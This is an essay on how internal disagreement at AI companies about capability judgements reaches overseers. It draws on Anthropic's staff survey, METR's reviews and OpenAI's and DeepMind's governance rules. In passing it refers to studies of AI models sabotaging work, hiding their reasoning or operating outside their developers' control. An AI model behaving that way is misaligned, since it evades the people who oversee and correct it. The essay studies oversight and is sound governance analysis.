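# How disagreement inside AI companies about what their systems can do should reach boards, regulators and the public

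## What AI company staff disagree about, and who is meant to hear of it

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish judgements about how capable and dangerous those systems are, and the staff who build and test the systems do not always agree with these judgements. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company added in the private version of the same document that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

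Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a capability threshold for AI that automates AI research. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a company has said it will add safeguards or change its conduct. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet this one. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline pace, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend looks likely to bring further acceleration.

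METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read both versions of the August document and used a figure in the private one to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". The others may have leaned the other way or been unable to tell, but nobody could have guessed that from the sentence Anthropic gave the public.

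Overseers, meaning anyone outside a company's management who has the job or the right to check on the company, usually see its official judgement, the single conclusion it puts its name to. They seldom see dissent, meaning stated disagreement from someone who helped form that judgement or had the same evidence. How much dissent they should see, and by what route, is unsettled.

### Four kinds of disagreement

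Staff can disagree about what the evidence shows. If a company's models improved unusually fast over a year, one researcher might credit the AI systems that now write most of the code, while another might credit new chips and new hires. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on internal data. METR says much of that data had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained unsure what to make of it. A disagreement like this is best heard by someone who has access to the data and the skill to analyse it.

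People who agree on every fact can still disagree about what a threshold means. One of Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed the wording to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and then reported that its models might give such actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. An employee who thought the old wording was right could accept all the test results and still conclude that the models had crossed the threshold. This disagreement is closer to a legal argument than a scientific one, and it should go to whoever approved the rule or relies on it, such as a board or a regulator.

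People also disagree about forecasts, and under Anthropic's policy a forecast can be enough to meet the threshold, because expecting the doubling counts as much as observing it. On November 10, 2026, the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a document judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Since nobody can check a forecast on the day it is made, it should reach people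 who have to act before the outcome is known, and someone should keep a record so that others can score it afterwards.

Staff also disagree about what should be done. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed Coxon's account of the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. But he also said that Anthropic was trying its best, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The two seem close on the size of the danger, but they disagree about whether working at Anthropic is a defensible response to it.

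Knowing a model well gives a researcher no special authority over whether humanity should take a risk of that size. Legislatures and voters have a better claim to decide that, and they can hear the arguments without seeing confidential data. Disagreements over evidence, thresholds and forecasts are different because the judgements can be checked against a data set, a text or a later outcome. An overseer who receives only the conclusion is missing information about how likely it is to be wrong, some of which a better reporting rule could restore. The two kinds of disagreement are not fully separate, because someone who wants the company to slow down may well find ambiguous data more worrying than someone whose project depends on the next release.

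### How a company arrives at one answer

Anthropic's procedure is among the better documented. Staff test a new model and ask colleagues who use it what it can and cannot do. They then write a risk report, in which a developer argues how much danger its systems pose. Such reports are often published with passages removed. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) begins with sabotage by the company's own models and bases its argument on claims about what to expect given experience with earlier models, what training had rewarded, and what testers had found before release.

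Internal review comes next. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR to review the argument, and published both reviews. Executives then decide whether a threshold has been crossed. They have to answer yes or no, however much opinions differed beforehand.

This procedure now relies more on staff opinion because the tests have become less informative. A test can distinguish two models only if at least one of them still fails part of it. Once strong models pass nearly everything, a high score shows only a minimum level of ability. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results. By the time of Anthropic's February report, models had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so it based its judgement about automated research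 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Outside evaluators also rely on staff. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it drew largely on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

Staff impressions also serve to cross-check other estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, asked how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

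- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
- Better algorithms come in turn from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times.
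- Easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so by now the figure may need to be about ten.

Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelve. The two figures are close, but Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain. METR has run controlled trials with programmers on whether people judge AI's effect on their own work well, and it doubts that they do.

### Who could act on a disagreement, and what reaches them

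A board of directors can hold back a release, order a second look or replace the executives. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in how the company is governed. Since Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026, the trust may request outside review of a risk report, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reads the company's share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trust can therefore count only on briefings from the company, and management presumably decides whether those briefings mention anyone who disagreed.

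Outside assessors cannot stop anything, but they can test the company's reasoning and disagree with it in public. Their access varies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal risk report alone. The terms let Anthropic veto publication, but the company removed nothing. For METR's study of research acceleration, Anthropic gave METR access to its internal measurements and forecasts and let it interview staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

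A regulator with the right powers could demand the underlying data or block a model, but US federal officials mostly lack such powers over AI developers. MINT Research describes a Senate draft that would have required companies to alert the Commerce Department promptly to significant jumps in capability and let the government sue to block models that broke the rules. The draft stalled in July 2026. Anthropic was among the objectors and argued for public risk disclosures like those some states already require. A duty to report jumps would have made internal disagreement an immediate practical problem, because someone at the company would have had to decide whether a jump had happened.

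Legislators can compel testimony and write laws, but in practice they receive replies to their letters, and statements from people who agree to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, for example, gave the Senate written testimony in September 2026 (METR). Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic in August about security incidents involving its models. His office's follow-up letter listed questions the company had "failed to fully answer", including whether anyone inside or outside had warned it of the risk. Mowshowitz has since urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

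Investors can sell their shares, or sue if a company misled them, so management has a reason to be careful about what it tells them. In the October 26 version of its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its sale of shares, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it amended the passage to admit that this had already happened, and on November 10 it added that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of that decision on the company's news and policy pages.

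The public, which can vote, complain and take its custom elsewhere, gets the redacted risk reports, the documents that accompany new models, and whatever employees choose to post. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. If so, publishing dissent would not be enough, because readers could not tell exactly what the dissenters were rejecting.

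### The comparison with intelligence estimates

Governments have faced a version of this problem for much longer. A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question such as whether another country is building a nuclear weapon. The agencies negotiate its text line by line, and an agency that does not accept a conclusion may record its dissent in the document.

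An estimate, like a risk report, relies on secret evidence, so many readers cannot check the conclusion and have to decide how far to trust it. In both cases, the authors also have to judge from incomplete evidence that fits more than one explanation.

The comparison with intelligence agencies is weaker when it comes to who is disagreeing. Each agency has its own head, budget and staff, so an analyst whose agency dissents has an institution's support. A researcher at an AI company works for the same chief executive as everyone on the other side of the argument. Unlike an intelligence agency, the company also profits from its own conclusion, since a finding that a model is below a threshold can spare it expense and delay. But the incentive can also favor finding greater capabilities. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan. On that reading,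 a high estimate of acceleration could please investors even while it triggers duties under the safety policy, so the dissenters inside a company may not always be the ones who see more danger.

People who have thought about how disagreement should reach overseers hold five main views:

- A company should settle the disagreement inside and report one judgement, for which its leaders answer.
- It should print the dissent beside the official judgement, with the dissenters' reasons.
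- Someone should have the job of arguing against the official judgement before the company adopts it.
- Outsiders should question the staff themselves instead of relying on management's account of what staff think.
- Each employee should be free to take a dissent outside the company, with the law as protection against retaliation.

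## What outsiders have learned of such disagreement so far

In two cases, both at Anthropic, outsiders can compare what people inside the company thought with what it published. One is a staff survey from early 2026 about whether a new model could do a junior researcher's job. The other is the August sentence about a "factor of 2", which is relevant to the threshold Anthropic said in November it had met.

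### Sixteen people and one question

For its February risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could automate AI research. The company relied mainly on answers from 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Staff were to assume only modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)."

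Anthropic gave METR the full list of questions, so the survey's framing is public too. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". In Anthropic's scheme of safeguards, ASL-4 is one tier above the one that applied to Opus 4.6. An opening line described the survey to staff as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The crucial question was in a table whose label referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anyone filling in the form could therefore tell what a high answer would mean for the company and which answer it expected.

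Five of the 16 still chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up only with those five, by direct message. It then wrote in the system card, the document released with the model, that they had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". It wrote in the risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

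The claim was firmer still in the summary table at the front of the report, where Anthropic called Opus 4.6 "far from" the point of fully automating research in key fields and rated the risk "very low". In the body, Anthropic wrote only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point, which left open the possibility that it was fairly close.

Anthropic knew that this kind of evidence was soft. It had promised to write fuller sabotage risk reports for its future frontier models, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 repeats the promise. Anthropic also accepted that if it grew less confident about what Opus 4.6 could not do, its risk reports would have to be more comprehensive.

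### METR's objections

METR started its review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, and published in May. The review has two versions. The original judges the report as METR received it, and the updated one assumes that Anthropic would make two corrections. METR recommended using the original. It graded each objection as minor, significant or critical, depending on how much it threatened the report's conclusion.

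| METR's objection | Grade | Remedy METR expected or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered every chance from 0% to 50% | Significant | Add an answer such as "<1%", or let people give any percentage |
| People may not judge AI's effect on their own work accurately | Significant | Track other signs, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant (original review only) | State that one person never directly answered |
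| AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it | Significant | Use the same additional signs |
| Anthropic did not argue explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | Make the argument, ideally with evidence comparing fields |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | None |
| The title, opening line and table label may have steered people towards "no" | Minor | Use neutral wording |
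| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Ask more people, and describe how long they had used the model |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements to scaffolding | Minor (original review only) | Restore the word |

Anthropic's summary left out the word "modest", and the omission matters a little more than it seems to. Without that word, the summary suggested that the model could not replace a researcher after any improvements, which is harder to show than that it could not do so after modest ones.

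METR called none of its objections critical, and it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But its reasons differed from Anthropic's. Its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible report that it could. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

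So the official judgement was probably right, even though the survey was poor support for it. METR could be confident partly because the three months in the question had roughly passed by May. Such late confirmation is of limited use to an overseer who has to act in February. By May Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in direct messages than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on these five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

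If a company corrects mistakes in only one direction, the total moves in that direction, even when nobody is pressured and everyone is candid. It is sensible to go back to people who give surprising answers, because some of them will have misread the question. But some of the 11 who chose "unlikely" might also have misread it, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, and nobody went back to them.

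It is also unclear how much dissent there was to report. Anthropic's explanation covers people who had answered a different question, and so did not disagree with the official judgement, as well as people who did disagree, at least for a while, but changed their minds after a message from the survey's organisers. Anthropic gives no number for either group.

### How much the lowest answer concealed

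Suppose all 16 employees had put the chance of Opus 4.6 replacing a junior researcher at 5%. They would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have written that no participant believed the model met the threshold. If all 16 had instead put the chance at 45%, which is close to a coin toss, they would have chosen the same answer and Anthropic could have published the same sentence.

All 16 people were judging the same model, so if each of them says 45%, the group's estimate is also 45%. Having 16 people separately choose "unlikely" does not lower it.

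The answer also hides disagreement within the group. If 14 people say 2% and two say 49%, the average is about 8%, the same as if all 16 say 8%. An overseer would want to talk to the two outliers in the first group, but the published line would be the same in both cases.

The follow-up also removed information. If every answer other than "unlikely" meant a chance of at least 50%, the five people who originally gave such answers brought the average for all 16 to at least 15.6%, even if the other 11 thought the chance was zero. After the follow-up, the responses no longer implied a minimum above zero. The 15 people who had answered could have averaged anything from zero to just under 50%, and the sixteenth person's view was unknown.

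METR proposed either adding a "<1%" answer or asking for a percentage, and asking for a percentage is better. If everyone had chosen "<1%", Anthropic could have supported the words "very low". But people whose estimate was 5% would still have given the same answer as people whose estimate was 45%, unless Anthropic had also divided that range. Percentages would separate these two groups, and someone could score the estimates later. METR has doubts about how well people judge these things, so nobody should read much into the difference between 5% and 8%, but the difference between 5% and 45% is hard to dismiss as noise.

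### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By the time of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research, and one way to meet it was a doubling in the pace of progress. This partly addresses METR's complaint that research could accelerate dramatically before AI automated all of it. It also meant that a great deal depended on the figure for how much progress had sped up.

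In August, the public learned only that the number was below two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic also told readers Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production software.

In the private version, Anthropic admitted that it might have passed two. It gave a central estimate just below two and, according to Brinsa, said that this was more likely to be too high than too low. The public sentence was therefore a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess, but it omitted how close that guess was to two and that the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

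That is hard to dispute, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below two and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. When METR later estimated the pace up to October, its main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It found a pace about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is more than 40 times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. An official judgement that reports only which side of two the estimate fell on leaves out most of what a reader needs, much as "unlikely" did in the survey, because a company could write the same sentence whether it thought the chance that it had passed two was 5% or 45%.

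The private passage does not show whether Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. It could record a doubt that all the authors shared, or a compromise between people who leaned different ways. But Brinsa reports that staff had no consensus on a closely related question, how much of the speed-up came from AI, and the threshold depends on that too. METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Most, but not all, of those who worked on METR's assessment settled on an overall pace of about twice the old rate, and the team said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised it.

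The public figures rose only gradually over the autumn. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model and then 1.9 from METR. These numbers do not all come from the same measure, and "at least 1.5" is compatible with a figure of 2. Still, a reader who followed them would have thought in October that Anthropic was approaching a doubling, although an indicator in the company's private report was already at 1.97 in August. Outsiders could not easily have worked this out, because the scores that ruled out a single jump with no lasting change in pace were those of unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of released models were compatible with such a jump.

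### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, and when

On November 5, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, METR published its view that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold, although they had seen much of the same evidence and agreed about the danger.

Readers could not check METR's view for themselves because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic told METR that these were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

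Anthropic's position changed within about a week. At the start of November, it warned in its filing for the sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra, who had read only the public version of METR's assessment, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations, and said it was not relying "on what we have observed from current models".

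Anthropic said in November that it now expected to see enough acceleration. This was compatible with METR's claim that models from July might already have crossed the line, but did not concede it. Under the policy in force since July 8, however, an expected doubling was already enough to meet the threshold. The August sentence described the present pace of research, so it could have been accurate even if Anthropic already expected a doubling and had therefore met the threshold. To find out whether it had, an overseer would need to know what the company's researchers were forecasting in August. A board could ask for those forecasts, as could a regulator with the right powers, but the public would see them only if Anthropic published them.

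### Doubts that someone had written down

In both cases, the doubt was recorded in writing, but Anthropic left it out of the summary. Five employees had entered their answers on a form, and the private report included the sentence about exceeding two. Outsiders learned of the doubt without a leak because METR could compare a fuller document with a shorter one. Part of the survey record was already public, so anyone who read the system card alongside the risk report could have learned about the five answers, but not that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question.

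Neither case proves that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. People who have to reduce many pages to one line tend to keep the conclusion and drop the qualifications. Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about the August report as a whole. He thought Anthropic had conceded versions of several of his objections in it without changing its conclusions.

A rule about summaries could have prevented both losses, and the company would only have had to copy out words or numbers it already had. Such a rule would not help with doubts that nobody wrote down. If an employee saw the title of the survey, guessed which answer was welcome and chose "unlikely", comparing documents would not reveal that.

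### The other companies

Anthropic appears in both cases because it publishes risk reports and lets outsiders review them. A developer that published no such reports would have avoided this criticism. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and told it about the missing answer, which was the most awkward fact in the review. It could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions. In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said its technical employees could read the redacted passages and it would ask reviewers inside and outside the company whether the redactions were appropriate.

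Apart from what employees have said in public or on resigning, much less is known about how staff opinions become official judgements at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI than at Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, joined Anthropic in a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would start to operate outside their control. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That is encouraging about access, but the study did not examine disagreement among the people who build the agents. The lack of similar cases at these four companies is not evidence that their staff disagree less than Anthropic's do.

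## The view that disagreement should be settled inside and one judgement reported

The first of the five views is the closest to what AI companies already do. Its supporters want staff to argue inside the company and settle their disagreements there. British cabinet ministers work under a similar convention. They can argue freely in private, but once the cabinet has decided, each of them must defend the decision in public or resign.

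### The case for a single judgement

Someone has to decide whether to release a model, and if the decision turns out badly, the board needs to know who made it. A chief executive who publishes "the risk is very low" alongside three dissents could later point to whichever dissent proved right. The law can also impose duties on the people who decide. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware oblige its directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety decisions. Such a duty would be hard to enforce if it were unclear who had made the decision.

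Overseers also need an answer they can use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, reported that the company's Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards. If OpenAI had published a range of staff opinions instead, customers and officials would have had to choose between them, mostly with less expertise than the people who disagreed.

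The third argument is that a dissenter's reasons will often depend on material the company has grounds to withhold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the company to redact a risk report to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or protect someone's privacy.

Finally, supporters of this view expect people to argue more freely when outsiders will not read what they say. A researcher who expects journalists to see an objection might soften it, or exaggerate it to get attention. This assumption about how people behave could be wrong.

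The first two arguments show that a company needs one decision, but not that it should leave its doubts out of what it reports. Anthropic's leaders could have taken responsibility for "roughly two, and possibly more" as well as for "not yet by a factor of 2". The argument from secrecy is a stronger case for withholding a dissenter's reasons than for withholding the fact of dissent. A company can disclose that two of its five reviewers thought a model had crossed a threshold without revealing how it trained the model.

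The view is most plausible if dissent goes up to the board, which can see secret evidence, and no further. The public would then get one judgement from people whom a well-informed board could overrule, but this only works if the board hears about the dissent.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's current policy sets out what happens once its experts have drafted a risk report:

1. Anthropic asks for "comprehensive internal feedback", particularly on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. It usually consults trusted outsiders as well.
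2. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with training or release.
3. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

For risk reports, the trust can rely on more than briefings, which is a strength. If a reviewer objects in writing at the first step, the directors and trustees should see the objection.

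But nobody has to answer the objection. The drafters "may" use feedback to improve the report, and the chief executive can approve it without explaining why a critic was wrong. The policy doesn't specify whether the board gets the feedback in the reviewers' own words or in a summary. The board normally gets the feedback after the decision, but if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

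Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The rule about passing on feedback covers only the risk reports, so a dispute about a single release might reach the directors late or not at all.

More people can object once a report is final. Anthropic promises to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted one with all staff who have regular clearance. Employees who think the public version leaves out too much can raise this. Anthropic must get an outside review if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust agrees with them and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

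Staff who believe the company has broken its policy can use a separate route and report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board hears about these reports every quarter, whether or not Anthropic finds them justified. An update Anthropic published in March 2026 also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. This route is for breaches of the rules, so an employee who thinks colleagues followed every step but reached the wrong conclusion has no breach to report.

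### OpenAI's rules

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff run automated tests before a release and report the results to a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides.

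OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI says its leaders can also act without the group, so that it cannot "filibuster".

Members of the group that advises OpenAI's leaders can object, and any employee can raise concerns about breaches of the company's framework or about how the company applies it. This employee route is broader than Anthropic's route for reporting breaches. OpenAI promises to investigate possible breaches, but its leaders do not have to tell the group why they reject its advice.

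OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee could also delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. These powers are stronger than those Anthropic's policy spells out for its board. But OpenAI's decision-making rules do not require anyone to tell the committee that the advisory group was split. OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning, and the chair can settle a close disagreement, so a recommendation that half the members opposed could look the same as a unanimous one unless the directors knew to ask about dissent.

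OpenAI has since proposed stricter rules for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Under the early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, the team must write a safety case, an argument that the training is safe, before it starts or continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone else must then write a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case.

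The guidelines finally require someone to answer an objection. But OpenAI was still putting them into practice in September, and they cover training, while the 2025 rules cover releases. A member of the Safety Advisory Group who opposes a release still has no veto.

The release rules may soon change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, refers to the 2025 rules for how the company governs releases.

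Accounts also differ on who now brings the evidence together. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, and told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If each lead covers one subject and Jain combines their views, Jain's summary could determine how much of their disagreement reaches anyone else.

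### Google DeepMind's rules

Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the February 2025 version, the company tests models for signs that they are approaching a "critical capability level", its name for a capability threshold. When a model reaches an early-warning score, staff draw up a response plan, which goes to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council for approval. A September 2025 revision extended formal safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

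Council members can presumably object when they consider a plan. But the February 2025 framework has no procedure for a member who is outvoted, does not require anyone to reply to an objection, and does not provide for telling the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that anyone disagreed. Alphabet's directors may learn of such disputes in other ways, but Google DeepMind's written policy gives outsiders less reason to think so than the other companies' policies do.

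### A middle case: the pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic once published its internal reviewers' opinion under their names. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, then several months old. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. This conclusion relied on three main claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

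Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for flaws in such arguments. They could read every redacted passage and had evidence that was not in the report. The company also asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

The reviewers agreed with the authors about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. Bowman and colleagues largely accepted the criticism, though not every concern, and listed some possible improvements in an appendix. They thought that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. They did not give a precise probability of catastrophe because they thought the possible routes to one were too poorly understood for them to agree on a number.

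This gives the first view some support. The report went through several rounds of revision with the internal team and METR, and Anthropic says the drafting and review led to substantial changes in its account of the threats and to changes in how it trains models. Some objections therefore led to changes before anyone outside the process saw them. The published review contains only the objections that remained, so it probably understates how much the two sides disagreed at the start.

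Publishing the review also did no obvious harm to the official judgement. Readers still got one conclusion from named authors, and they could see that two colleagues with fuller access accepted it but found parts of the argument weak.

However, little depended on this report, which was a practice exercise. Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold at which its policy would have required one. The Stress-Testing team had written a separate report on the evidence for that more consequential determination. Anthropic gave the team's report to METR but did not include it in the publication, so the public could not read the internal reviewers' opinion of the determination, though it could read their opinion of the practice exercise.

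The process was also slow. Anthropic finished the main draft on August 20 and published the report on October 28. By then it had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the report's argument did not cover. If a company had to finish this kind of review before every release, its managers would be under pressure to shorten it.

The pilot shows that Anthropic was willing to publish criticism of its reasoning from reviewers who agreed with its conclusion. The harder test would be whether it would publish a signed internal review that rejected the conclusion.

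### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, dissent at OpenAI reached the board, and the directors acted on it. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had six members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI agreed to bring him back.

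Toner described the complaints on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said two executives had come to the directors the previous October, described their experiences with Altman and supplied screenshots and other documents. In a deposition on October 1, 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

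Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions go away. He had also waited until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Much of the memo was second-hand, and Sutskever testified that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

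The directors also said that management had kept things from them. According to Toner, the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had more than once given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) gives two examples involving model approval. Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, the panel turned out to have approved only one. Microsoft also began testing GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors learned this from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

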